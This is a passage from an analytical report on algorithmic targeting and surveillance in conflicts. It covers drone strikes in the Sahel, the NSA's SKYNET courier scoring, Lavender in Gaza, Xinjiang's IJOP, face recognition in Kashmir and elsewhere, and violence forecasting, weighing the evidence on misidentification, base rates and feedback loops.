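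Vandermeersch also traced footage of two strikes on the town of Amasrakad on 17 March 2024, the first on a parked pickup and the second on a nearby compound. The army said it had killed many terrorists. Kouadio (2026) reports in *Mali : plusieurs frappes militaires ont touché des civils* that all seven survivors and witnesses Amnesty International interviewed denied this. Amnesty counted 13 civilians dead, including seven children. According to its *Mali drone strikes killed 13 civilians including seven children in Amasrakad* (2024), one man said his wife and six of his children had been sheltering in the compound.

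Yvan Guichaoua, a researcher at the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies, told the investigators that the strikes appeared to fit a pattern of "guilt by location", in which the army may treat people as targets because of where they are. The closed zone beside the Gaza fence worked on the same principle, but Mali has no fence or mapped boundary. In a region where separatists and jihadists hold towns, such a rule would cover most residents.

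The investigation gives strong evidence of what happened at each site but weak evidence of how often it happens. The investigators could locate only strikes with usable footage, which they call a fraction of the total. The army chooses what to broadcast, presumably the strikes it is proud of, so the rate of civilian deaths in the rest could be higher or lower. The video also can't show what the army knew beforehand. The vehicle at Zouera may have carried supplies for fighters, in which case the girls died beside a real target and had not been misidentified.

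Other groups have recorded strikes that didn't appear in the footage. Human Rights Watch's *A family erased in Mali* (2025) reports that a drone hit a tent at Tangatta on the evening of 13 November 2025 and killed seven members of one Tuareg family, five of them children. In 2026 the organisation documented apparent drone strikes on two villages in central Mali, which killed 12 children and teenagers at Guimbé on 25 April and ten adults at Tené on 17 May. What role AI played in these strikes, if any, is unknown, and the army has not explained how it picks targets.

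The Sentry, an American group that investigates the financing of conflicts, found that Malian crews fly the Turkish drones but that permission to strike can come from commanders of Africa Corps, the Russian force that fights alongside them. People it interviewed said that drones had sometimes identified targets for Russian aircraft to bomb, according to allAfrica's *Un rapport de The Sentry enquête sur le rôle de l'Africa Corps* (2026). Each such strike adds a hand-off like the one that went wrong in Kunar, but between two armies that speak different languages.

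### Turkish drones in Burkina Faso and Ethiopia

HumAngle's *The Human Price of Turkish AI-Powered Drone Rush Across Africa* (2026) traces the TB2 drone from its maker, Baykar, to several African wars, using interviews with local people, footage and databases of strikes. In Ethiopia's Amhara region, where the government is fighting the Fano militia, a drone fired on nuns and local women and children as they sorted grain under a tree at a monastery on 21 July, killing two nuns and injuring 11 people. Residents say earlier strikes killed about 50 people at a market in Arge in November 2024 and more than 100 in the town of Gedeb in April 2025. The government says it hit Fano fighters in both places.

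The men at Bounti had also taken shelter under trees, and Mali's army treated gathering under cover as evidence against the people at Hassi Laghdaf. Civilians shelter under trees for shade, although fighters also do so to hide from drones.

In Burkina Faso, a drone strike on a market at Bouro on 3 August 2023 killed 28 men. State television presented it as a successful attack on Islamist fighters. Three survivors told Human Rights Watch, VOA reported, that four motorbikes carrying fighters had entered the market at the moment of the strike, when hundreds of civilians were there. The crew may have correctly identified the men on the motorbikes as fighters but mistaken everyone else for fighters too, or disregarded the risk to them. Human Rights Watch also found that three Islamist fighters had died along with the civilians at the Kokoloko market in Niger.

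HumAngle blames much of this on training. Ukrainian crews trained for around three months at Baykar's centre in Turkey, and Nigeria sent 35 officers and 11 soldiers for training in 2022. HumAngle found no evidence of comparable training for crews from Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali or Ethiopia. Baykar's published course outline covers cameras, lasers and maps, but not how to interpret civilians' everyday movements.

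Better training would probably help, but HumAngle doesn't compare the error rates of crews with and without it, and American crews with far more training still hit the harvesters in Nangarhar. Even a good crew wouldn't learn that the people under a tree were nuns by watching for another hour.

HumAngle's title uses the term "AI-powered", but HumAngle documents no case of software identifying a target. The experts it quotes blame operators, poor intelligence and missing checks on the ground. Baykar advertises automatic take-off, landing and navigation, and semi-autonomous modes in which the drone gathers and analyses data, but an autopilot that follows a route doesn't decide who is a fighter. The role of AI in the strikes in Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and Niger is therefore unknown, as it is in the strike on Tudun Biri in Nigeria, which HumAngle also attributes to AI-enabled drones.

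### Fishers and gold miners

Chad's air force has twice been accused of killing large numbers of Nigerian fishermen on Lake Chad, in strikes in October 2024 and May 2026. In the first case, jets bombed the island of Tilma three days after Boko Haram killed about 40 people at a Chadian base. Babakura Kolo, the leader of a militia that fights the jihadists, told reporters that the air force had mistaken the fishermen for the attackers. An unnamed Chadian officer said that fighters often blend in with fishermen and farmers, which makes them hard to tell apart (Taipei Times, 2024).

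Kolo spoke of scores of dead, while a Channels Television correspondent counted six dead and five injured (*Chad's army accused of killing scores of fishermen in Nigeria*, 2024). The Chadian government "firmly" denied killing civilians (TRT Afrika, *Chad denies killing civilians in air strikes against militants*). Nobody has published an investigation that could settle the number. A fishermen's leader told Capital FM (2026) that the search for bodies after the 2026 strikes went slowly, partly because Boko Haram controls many of the canoes searchers needed.

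The fishing trade also makes it harder to tell who is a fighter. In August 2026 a report on Nigerian air strikes around the lake, republished by allAfrica, listed four "terrorists" killed, including a long-serving collector of fishing taxes for Islamic State's West African branch. He may well have belonged to the group, but an analyst who mapped his contacts would have found mainly fishermen.

Miners work under similar conditions. On 30 July 2024, days after Tuareg separatists had defeated Malian and Russian forces near Tinzaouaten, drones struck the same area on the Algerian border. One local official counted at least six dead civilians, from Sudan, Niger and Chad, and another official counted ten. The separatists said that dozens of people had been killed and that the victims were gold miners, according to an AFP report carried by African Insider. They have an interest in a high figure,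 but the victims' nationalities fit gold miners better than Tuareg rebels. Airwars records a 2011 drone strike in Pakistan that killed several men whom reporters later identified as chromite workers. It is unknown whether AI played a role in any of the strikes on fishers or miners.

### How many deaths come from misidentification

A strike can kill civilians because the crew took them for fighters, or because they were near a target the crew had identified correctly. Better identification would prevent only the first kind of death. Official statements often obscure the difference. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, quote an American general who told the Senate that a hospital was "mistakenly struck", and a finding that deaths in a 2019 strike in Syria "were accidental". Neither phrase makes clear who the attackers thought they were hitting.

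*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation of more than 1,300 confidential military assessments from the air war against Islamic State, provides the best available count of misidentified civilians. Misidentification was a factor in only 4% of the Pentagon's cases, but at the sites reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. Incidents involving misidentification at those sites therefore harmed, on average, more than twice as many civilians as other incidents, probably because the crews were aiming at the people they hit.

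The gap between 4% and 17% probably has to do with the evidence each side used. Military reviewers relied heavily on the video and intelligence that had misled the crew, while reporters talked to the neighbours. Reviewers did catch the error in one 2015 case from Ramadi, Iraq, where troops had seen a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" that turned out to be a child. That case predates Maven, so AI played no role. In other cases, men on motorcycles who seemed to be riding in an attack formation turned out to be ordinary riders.

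Khan's figures don't transfer easily to the Sahel, because the reporters did not pick their sites at random and the American campaign included heavy bombing of cities, where many people die near real targets. No one has published a comparable count for Mali, Ethiopia or Lake Chad. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, which HumAngle cites, counted more than 940 civilians killed by armed drones in Africa since November 2021, but that total includes both people mistaken for fighters and people killed near real targets.

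### When a strike record becomes a training label

A wrong strike can also lead software to repeat the mistake. Software that infers who is a fighter needs examples of fighters, and an army's record of past strikes is an obvious source. If the record lists a dead farmer as a fighter, all the sensor data collected on him before he died becomes an example of how fighters behave. Software trained on enough such records will flag other farmers who behave as he did.

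Testing against the same records wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose an archive holds 100 strikes on night camps with motorcycles, of which 70 hit fighters and 30 hit herders, and the army recorded all 100 as fighters. Software that flags every such camp will score 100% precision on the archive, though its real precision is 70%. More data of the same kind won't help either. Random clerical errors would partly cancel out, but these errors all label civilians as fighters, because crews make them when civilians look like fighters from the air. If the software's alerts lead to new strikes, those strikes will add more of the same errors to the archive.

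Some civilians killed in American strikes have been recorded as fighters. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they believed were Islamic State staging areas at Tokhar in northern Syria and reported 85 fighters killed. Khan found that they had hit houses where farming families were sheltering, and that more than 120 villagers had died. The military later conceded only that between seven and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. The men in the van at Barisha were also recorded as combatants. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent.

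No army has disclosed that it trains targeting software on the results of its strikes, so the idea that false records are used to train such software is an inference. Maven's annotators labelled objects such as trucks and people, so a mistake about who was in a truck would not have entered those labels. Airan warns that flawed data could lead AI to make targeting errors, but names no system in which this has happened. The risk is greatest for software that scores people by their movements and contacts, because it can't learn without a list of who the fighters were.

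An army could avoid most of the problem by labelling the dead as fighters only when evidence other than the strike confirms it, such as a captured document or the armed group's own death notices. That would shrink the archive a great deal. It would also leave out the 13 people at Hassi Laghdaf until someone established who they were. Mali's army has recorded them as terrorists who hid their motorcycles.

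## Scoring people and matching faces

Scoring people and matching faces fail in different ways. Scoring ranks people by how closely they resemble known suspects, so it can flag someone no intelligence officer has heard of, while face matching can find only people already on a watchlist.

A scoring system learns from examples of fighters. The examples may be few, unlike the fighters nobody has found yet, or people wrongly labeled as fighters. A face matcher can confuse two similar faces. It can also correctly match a man to a list he should not be on, and checking his identity more closely will not reveal that error.

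### The NSA's search for couriers

The most detailed test of a scoring system to become public dates from June 2012. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces twenty slides in which analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) describe a search for people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The analysts had call records, but not the content of the calls, from about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. They described each phone by 80 features of its movement and use. One was the number of different cell towers it had connected to, because the known couriers travelled more than a typical Pakistani.

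The analysts had the phones of only seven known couriers. They tested their software in five steps:

1. Set aside one of the seven phones.
2. Train the software to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistani phones.
3. Score the phone they had set aside, along with 100,000 phones drawn at random, which they assumed belonged to innocent people.
4. Repeat until each of the seven had taken its turn.
5. Set the threshold so that half the couriers scored above it, and count how many random phones scored above it too.

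The simplest version measured how much each phone's data differed from the couriers' average, and it flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest flagged only 0.18%, or 180 of the 100,000. It is a large set of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether a phone used more than thirty towers in a month. The training program builds each tree from a different random part of the data, and a phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

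The analysts then searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier", kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and added them to the training data. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000.

The table below shows how many false alerts each rate would produce across all 55 million phones. The last column assumes, only for illustration, that 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers. The software would find 500 of them.

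| Training data | False alarm rate | False alerts among 55 million phones | Precision with 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| Known couriers and numbers from NSA reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |

Press accounts often pair the 0.008% false-alert rate with the count of 99,000 false alerts, which overstates the better version's false alerts more than twentyfold. Even with the correct count, Bayes' rule gives nine false alerts for every courier found, unless couriers were much more common than one phone in 55,000.

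Neither rate is reliable. With seven couriers, a miss rate of 50% means the software missed three or four phones. If it found four of the seven, its detection rate among all couriers could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The seven were also couriers the NSA had identified, and the careful ones it had missed may have used their phones differently.

The analysts chose the added numbers partly for their travel patterns, which biased the data. The software was also measuring those patterns, so the forest may have become better at finding frequent travellers rather than couriers. The added data made the result slightly worse on another measure, which rewards ranking the hidden courier near the top. The slides also don't show whether the analysts used the same random phones for training and testing. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, told Ars Technica in 2016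 that testing on the training records would make the results worthless.

An intelligence agency can act on only the highest scores instead of everyone above a threshold, and the analysts looked separately at the top 500 phones. The NSA was already collecting from 21 of them, where a random 500 would have included fewer than one, and the analysts concluded that they were on the right track. This is evidence that the ranking was better than chance. But the NSA's earlier interest in a phone shows only that someone had suspected its owner. If some of the 21 were among the numbers taken from intelligence reports, the software had ranked those phones highly after training on them. The other 479 could have belonged to new couriers or to ordinary people who travelled a lot.

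One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as probably that of Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide notes that he worked for Al Jazeera, but it also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, and gives his number in an American database of terrorism suspects. A reporter who covers militants travels to the towns where they are and calls people who know them, so his phone would look like a courier's. The same contacts may have put him in the database, in which case the score and the entry were not independent evidence.

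The slides do not show that a score led to a strike. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata", but he did not link that to SKYNET. Strikes in Pakistan from that period, including the one on the jirga at Datta Khel, are therefore still classed as "AI role unknown".

### Lavender in Gaza

A scoring system's precision can look very different where suspects are more common. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the Gaza war. They said that software called Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

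The officers described software that learns the characteristics of known operatives and looks for them in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a "target machine" could use: belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or changing address often. The book does not name Lavender.

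Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 lecture by the head of the unit's data science centre, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes that this was Lavender or shared its technology. The tool relied on positive-unlabeled learning, in which software learns from some confirmed members of a group and many people whom nobody has classified. The unclassified people include both civilians and undiscovered fighters, so the software has to estimate how many are fighters, usually by assuming that the known fighters are a fair sample of all fighters. If intelligence officers found most of the known fighters through their phone contacts, the software will give phone contacts too much weight.

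Some of the training examples were also doubtful. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Training on their communications would lead the software to treat rescuers' calls as similar to fighters' calls. According to the officers, Lavender did flag police and civil defence workers, along with militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

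About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

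The 90% is a precision, the share of marked people whom the staff judged to be correctly marked. Applied to 37,000 people, it would mean about 3,700 errors, a false positive rate of roughly 0.16% among everyone in Gaza who was not a militant. At a similar rate of 0.18%, SKYNET would have been wrong about 199 of every 200 people it flagged if there had been 1,000 couriers, a precision of 0.5%. The difference in precision comes almost entirely from the base rate, because known or suspected militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

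The true number of errors may well have been higher than 3,700. The staff had tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's schools, police and hospitals, and this is a looser standard than membership of its armed wing. They probably checked the names against much of the same intelligence that had produced them. A senior officer also told Abraham that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police and civil defence workers. If 90% of the 37,000 had been right, Lavender would have found about 33,000 militants, more than the 30,000 or so fighters that Israeli officials commonly attributed to Hamas before the war. That is possible if the figure includes Islamic Jihad, but the software would have had to miss very few fighters.

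Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the person wrongly marked is a woman. It does not protect a policeman, a male relative or a man misidentified because of his phone. Defenders of the practice argued that time was short. One source said that it was worth verifying senior commanders by hand, but that for junior militants the army accepted the margin of error. Another, an officer, trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Grief may well make a soldier a worse judge, but the army could also have compared the software with a calm analyst who had an hour for each name.

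Many of the deaths that Abraham describes did not result from misclassification. Two of the officers said that the army allowed the killing of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, often by bombing his home at night.

The Israeli army (IDF) denied the main claims. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It said the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which an officer described software that rates people by their likeness to known militants. The officer did agree with the army that people make the final decision.

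The lecture is good evidence that such software existed. The 37,000 names, the 90% and the 20 seconds come from unnamed officers, whose account Fortune (2024) said it could not verify. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, reasonably argues that nobody can fully test the reports unless the army opens its systems. No public record ties a specific score to a specific strike, so individual strikes in Gaza are "AI role unknown", however much the officers say Lavender contributed to the campaign as a whole.

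### Lawful acts as grounds for suspicion in Xinjiang

Officials themselves define the signs of suspicion used by China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The authorities in Xinjiang, a north-western region where Uyghurs and other Muslims live, built it during a campaign they describe as counter-terrorism, after a series of deadly attacks that included the 2014 bombing of an Urumqi market. The platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections and home visits, and sends officials the names of people to investigate.

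For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officials in Xinjiang used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system. The app directed officials to look into people who used an unusual amount of electricity, rarely spoke to their neighbours, often avoided the front door or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It also treated dozens of internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks. People could come under suspicion for driving a car or using a phone registered to someone else. Much of this needed no machine learning, since a simple rule can compare a driver's identity card with the car's registration.

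*China Cables* (2019), published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, includes an internal bulletin covering one week in June 2017. In four southern prefectures with about ten million people, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, or roughly one resident in 400. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In total, they detained about two thirds of the people flagged. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated.

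The bulletin's two-thirds figure reflects what officials did to the people flagged, so it does not measure the platform's precision. The bulletin gives no evidence that any of these people had planned violence. If officials detained people because the platform had named them, a high detention rate would show that they acted on its alerts but would not show whether the alerts were accurate.

In December 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a second leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. Officials had given terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining only about one in ten. Others were detained for studying the Quran without permission, for having relatives abroad, or because their phones had repeatedly been off.

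When the platform recorded that a man had switched off his phone, it was usually right. The error was treating this as a sign of terrorism, so a more accurate sensor would not have helped these people. A false alarm rate would not have exposed the error either, because the officials who wrote the rules also decided what counted as a correct alert. A fair test would have needed an outside standard, such as a court's finding that someone had helped to plan an attack.

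### How a face match works

Face-matching software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. When someone passes a camera, the software compares their list with the list for each face on the watchlist, and sends an alert if the difference from any of them is below a set threshold.

A longer watchlist produces more false alerts. If the chance of wrongly matching one innocent passer-by with one listed face is *f*, and the list has *N* faces, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about *N* × *f* when that product is small. With *f* at one in a million, a list of 1,000 faces wrongly flags about one passer-by in 1,000, and a list of 10,000 flags about one in 100. A police force that adds names freely therefore stops more people by mistake, even if every new name belongs on the list.

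This formula assumes the comparisons are independent, but comparisons of real faces are not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that false matches are more common between people of the same sex, similar age and shared regional origin. If most people on a watchlist are men from one valley, the software is more likely to falsely match other men from that valley than visitors from far away.

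### Face recognition on the Amarnath pilgrimage

In the summer of 2026, police in Kashmir used face recognition to monitor the pilgrimage to the Amarnath cave shrine. The pilgrimage ran for 57 days from 3 July, according to *Police Nab 3 OGWs Using Facial Recognition During Yatra* (2026). *Project Hawk Eye* lists 416 cameras along the route in Anantnag district, but it is unclear whether all of them match faces.

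On 8 July police announced that the system had flagged three men passing through the Sarbal area and that officers had arrested them as "overground workers", a term for unarmed helpers who shelter militants, carry supplies or pass messages. Wani (2026), in *Kashmir Police use facial recognition to arrest three alleged OGWs of militants*, described these as probably the first such arrests in Kashmir. Police detained a fourth man on 11 July after an alert at the X-ray point of the Nunwan base camp, according to Prokerala's *J&K Police detains overground worker at Nunwan in Anantnag by facial recognition* (2026). Kashmir Life's *Amarnath Yatra* (2026) reported that another man, from Pulwama, was also detained at Nunwan.

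Prokerala also reported that 201,008 pilgrims visited the shrine in the first eight days. If the system scanned each of them once, the expected number of false alerts depends on how often it wrongly matches a stranger. The table uses four assumed rates. Its last column counts the four detentions announced by 11 July as the only correct alerts.

| Assumed share of pilgrims wrongly matched | False alerts in eight days | Precision |
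|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,010 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 201 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 67% |

The police statements in these reports do not show which row applies. They mention the alerts that led to detention, but not the total number of alerts, the number of people officers stopped and released, or the size of the watchlist. The four detentions could have come from a system that was nearly always right or from one that wrongly stopped 250 people a day. The spokesperson nevertheless called the arrests a "successful detection" that showed the value of the technology.

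The lowest rates in the table are possible. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from about three million faces in the year to September 2025. At that rate, the police in Kashmir could expect fewer than one false alert in eight days. But London's officers usually set up cameras for a few hours in a chosen place, with a watchlist made for the occasion, and they report errors. Their results don't apply to a mountain route with different cameras, lighting and lists.

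Local men who lead ponies, carry loads and run tents and tea stalls are more exposed to these errors than pilgrims. They work on the route all season, and they are more likely than a pilgrim from southern India to resemble a listed man from Pulwama or Bandipora. A pony handler who passes the same camera twice a day would pass it 114 times in 57 days. If each pass carried an independent one in 10,000 chance of a false alert, his risk of at least one over the season would be about 1%. But if the system confused him with a particular listed man, he might be stopped almost every day until someone corrected the list or the threshold.

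The police said that officers verified all the men before detaining them. For a face match, this presumably meant checking documents and records to confirm that each was the person on the list. Such a check is effective against lookalikes, just as a passport number distinguishes air passengers who share a name, but it can't establish whether a man had helped militants. Armed men can demand food and shelter from a villager at gunpoint, so a record of what he gave them may be weak evidence of whose side he is on. None of these reports describes the evidence that put the men on the list, so although AI's role in the detentions is documented, it is unknown whether the men were misclassified.

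### Checkpoints in the West Bank, Gaza and southern Thailand

In the West Bank city of Hebron, Israeli forces use a face recognition system called Red Wolf at checkpoints that Palestinian residents have to cross to reach their homes. Amnesty International, in *Automated Apartheid* (2023), found that the system compares faces with a database made up only of Palestinians. People may be refused passage if they have no entry or if their entry marks them as wanted for questioning. Soldiers had helped to fill a related database by photographing Palestinians with a phone app. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that units competed for prizes for the most pictures, which gave them little reason to leave anyone out.

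Israel began using face recognition in Gaza during the war. Three unnamed Israeli intelligence officials confirmed this to the New York Times, whose report Ynetnews relayed. According to the officials, the system picked out the poet Mosab Abu Toha in November 2023 as he walked south with his family through a military checkpoint. Soldiers held him for two days before returning him to Gaza, and he said they beat him during that time. An officer told the newspaper that the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the software mistook Abu Toha for another man or the wanted list wrongly included him.

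In Thailand's southern border provinces, an insurgency among Malay Muslims has killed more than 7,000 people since 2004. In 2019 the authorities began requiring mobile phone users there to register their SIM cards with a photograph of their face, saying that insurgents used phones to set off bombs. People who did not register risked losing service. The army's internal security command also said it was linking about 8,200 cameras to AI software.

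A database of everyone's face may clear an innocent man whom a witness has confused with a bomber. But it also makes every resident a candidate whenever police search for an unknown face. By the formula above, a search against a million registered faces at a false match rate of one in a million would return one wrong person on average, even if the bomber had never registered. If a bomb maker uses a stolen or borrowed SIM card, the card's registered owner becomes the suspect, and the photograph on file will match that owner.

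### How strikes change what counts as normal

All these scores depend on an idea of normal behaviour, and military operations change that behaviour. The best measurement of this change comes from Yemen. In *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 billion calls and texts by about six million phone subscribers between January 2010 and October 2012. Each record gave a rough location by showing which towers had handled the call. The researchers studied 74 American drone strikes, leaving out 34 in rural areas without coverage, and followed everyone who had made a call within 15 miles of a strike at the time.

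On the day of a strike, people nearby travelled 24% farther than before, an extra 6.5 kilometres on average. Three weeks later they were still travelling 2.5 kilometres a day more than normal. About 4,500 people, or 5% of those nearby, left the area and stayed away for at least a day. Half returned within five days, but a quarter were still away after a month. Strikes that killed civilians displaced more people, but the strikes with no reported civilian deaths, which were the majority, also disrupted people's movements.

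Calling patterns also changed. The same researchers' *Hidden Costs of Precision*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes a strike near the town of Ja'ar shortly after midnight on 18 March 2012. Calls from the area rose 75% in the first ten minutes, and the people who received them doubled their own outgoing calls over the next hour and a half. Across all the strikes, about 84,000 people outside the affected areas received a call from someone inside within 80 minutes.

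The timing of these changes supports the conclusion that the strikes caused them, because movement had not been rising beforehand and ordinary subscribers could not have known when a strike was coming. Other research is consistent with this. *The effect of drone strikes on civilian communication* (Christia, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2022) had already found unusual calling after strikes in Yemen, and *Mobile phone data reveal the effects of violence on internal displacement* (Tai, Mehra and Blumenstock, 2022) found that deadly attacks in Afghanistan also drove people from their homes.

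Neither the Yemen study nor the Afghan one tested a scoring system, so the effect on scores is an inference, though a fairly direct one. A man who flees a strike uses many new cell towers, sleeps at a new address, and makes and receives calls in the middle of the night. SKYNET's analysts picked out couriers partly by how many towers their phones used, and the Unit 8200 commander's book lists frequent changes of address as a sign of a militant.

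Suppose software with a false alarm rate of 0.18% monitors 100,000 civilians near a strike. On an ordinary day it flags 180 of them. If 5,000 people then flee, and fleeing pushes one in ten of them over the threshold, the software flags another 500. Its false alarm rate has almost quadrupled with no change to the software, and a test from the week before would still show 0.18%. The extra alerts would appear just when a commander was most likely to be looking for escaped fighters.

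Fighters may change in the opposite direction. Bertolotti and colleagues cite evidence from Pakistan that fear of drones made militants move and communicate less. If the same happened in Yemen, fighters travelled and called less while civilians did so more. Both changes would have made a score that counts travel and calls as signs of a fighter worse at telling the two groups apart.

The researchers had to separate civilians from fighters themselves. They concluded that almost everyone displaced was a civilian, largely because 97% went to government-held territory and reports from the time suggested that al-Qaeda's fighters usually retreated to their own strongholds. This reasoning is sound for estimating how many civilians fled, but it would be a poor rule for judging an individual, since a civilian may well flee to a sister's house in a militant stronghold.

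Checkpoints probably have similar effects, though the Yemen data do not cover them. People who expect a face scan or a phone search may take back paths, travel at other hours, borrow a phone or leave their own at home. The platform in Xinjiang treated several of these habits as suspicious in themselves. A checkpoint can therefore lead its operators to report more suspicious behaviour, even if the number of insurgents stays the same.

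War also separates phones from their owners. An intelligence source told Abraham that people in Gaza constantly changed phones, lost them or gave them to a friend or a wife. Abraham reports that a system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked marked people and signalled when they entered their family homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool with this function. If a marked man has given his phone to his wife, such a tool may signal that he has come home when only she has.

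The same failure can cause a system to miss civilians who are still in an area. At the start of the war, Israeli officers showed journalists a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used data from more than a million phones to colour each block by how fully its residents had evacuated. Israel had by then cut the electricity that people needed to charge their phones. A family that stayed at home with a dead phone would appear to have left. Human Rights Watch warned that commanders could wrongly conclude that few or no civilians remained in an area and attack it.

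## Forecasting where violence will happen

Place-based forecasts map where violence is likely to happen next, whereas Israel's phone map of Gaza was meant to show where people were on a given day.

### How a forecast is made

Analysts divide a country into units, such as villages, municipalities or grid squares. For each unit they collect data on past incidents and often on other factors, such as population, ethnic make-up and terrain. They fit a model to earlier years, for which they know where violence broke out, and then use the latest data to estimate each unit's risk. Patrols, warnings or mediators then go to the units with the highest estimated risk.

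Some systems use only past incidents. PredPol, a program that many American police departments have used, treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the risk in region *r* at time *t*:

risk = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the region's long-run background rate. The sum runs over every past incident in the region, and t_i is the time of incident i. Each incident raises the risk by an amount that depends on θ, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω, so a burglary yesterday counts for more than one last month. In the American city that Jabri (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Policing*, the software scored squares 500 feet wide, and officers received a map of the 24 riskiest squares in each district for every shift.

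### Liberia: most violence caught, most warnings wrong

In *Predicting Local Violence* (2014), Blair, Blattman and Hartman published their forecast before they collected the results. They surveyed about 20 residents and four leaders in each of 242 towns and villages in three counties of Liberia, whose civil wars had ended in 2003. A town or village counted as violent if its leaders reported any of seven kinds of incident in the past year, none of which was part of an insurgency. These included murders, rapes, riots between tribes and trials by ordeal.

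They also took 56 risk factors from the surveys, from population to the share of residents who thought other tribes were violent. They trained four kinds of model to predict violence in 2010 from the 2008 risk factors, then used the 2010 risk factors to forecast violence in 2012. When interviewers went back in early 2013, 40 of the 242 villages (17%) reported violence. The last row of the table shows a much simpler rule, which predicted violence in every village that had reported it in 2010.

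| Method | Villages warned | Violent villages caught | Share of warnings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 168 | 37 of 40 (93%) | 78% |
| Lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors | 192 | 35 (88%) | 82% |
| Random forest | 146 | 26 (65%) | 82% |
| Neural network | 121 | 25 (63%) | 79% |
| Violence in 2010 | 42 | 15 (38%) | 64% |

The researchers highlighted that the lasso model caught 88% of the violent villages, but it issued warnings for 192 villages, or four in five. Choosing 192 villages at random would have caught about 32 of the 40 violent ones, only three fewer than the model did. Its warnings were right 18% of the time, and 17% of all villages were violent, so a village with a warning was barely more likely to be violent than average. Logistic regression improved more on random selection. It issued 168 warnings, and the same number of randomly chosen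 villages would have included only about 28 violent ones.

The researchers chose these thresholds because they judged a missed outbreak much worse than a false alarm. The models look somewhat better when judged on how they rank villages. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen violent village above a randomly chosen peaceful one. The lasso scored 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The test may also have been unusually hard, because county officials had nominated these villages for a dispute-resolution programme as especially prone to disputes.

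### Colombia and Indonesia: finding hot spots and missing escalations

Much richer data produced much better forecasts, though only of one kind. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Blattman, Dube and colleagues, 2019) studies Colombia and Indonesia as the best available cases. The Colombian data cover attacks and clashes between guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army in 1,023 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, as reported by 25 newspapers and a network of Catholic priests. The Indonesian data cover ethnic, religious, electoral and land violence in each subdistrict from 1998 to 2014, as reported by local newspapers. The paper also uses several hundred other facts about each place.

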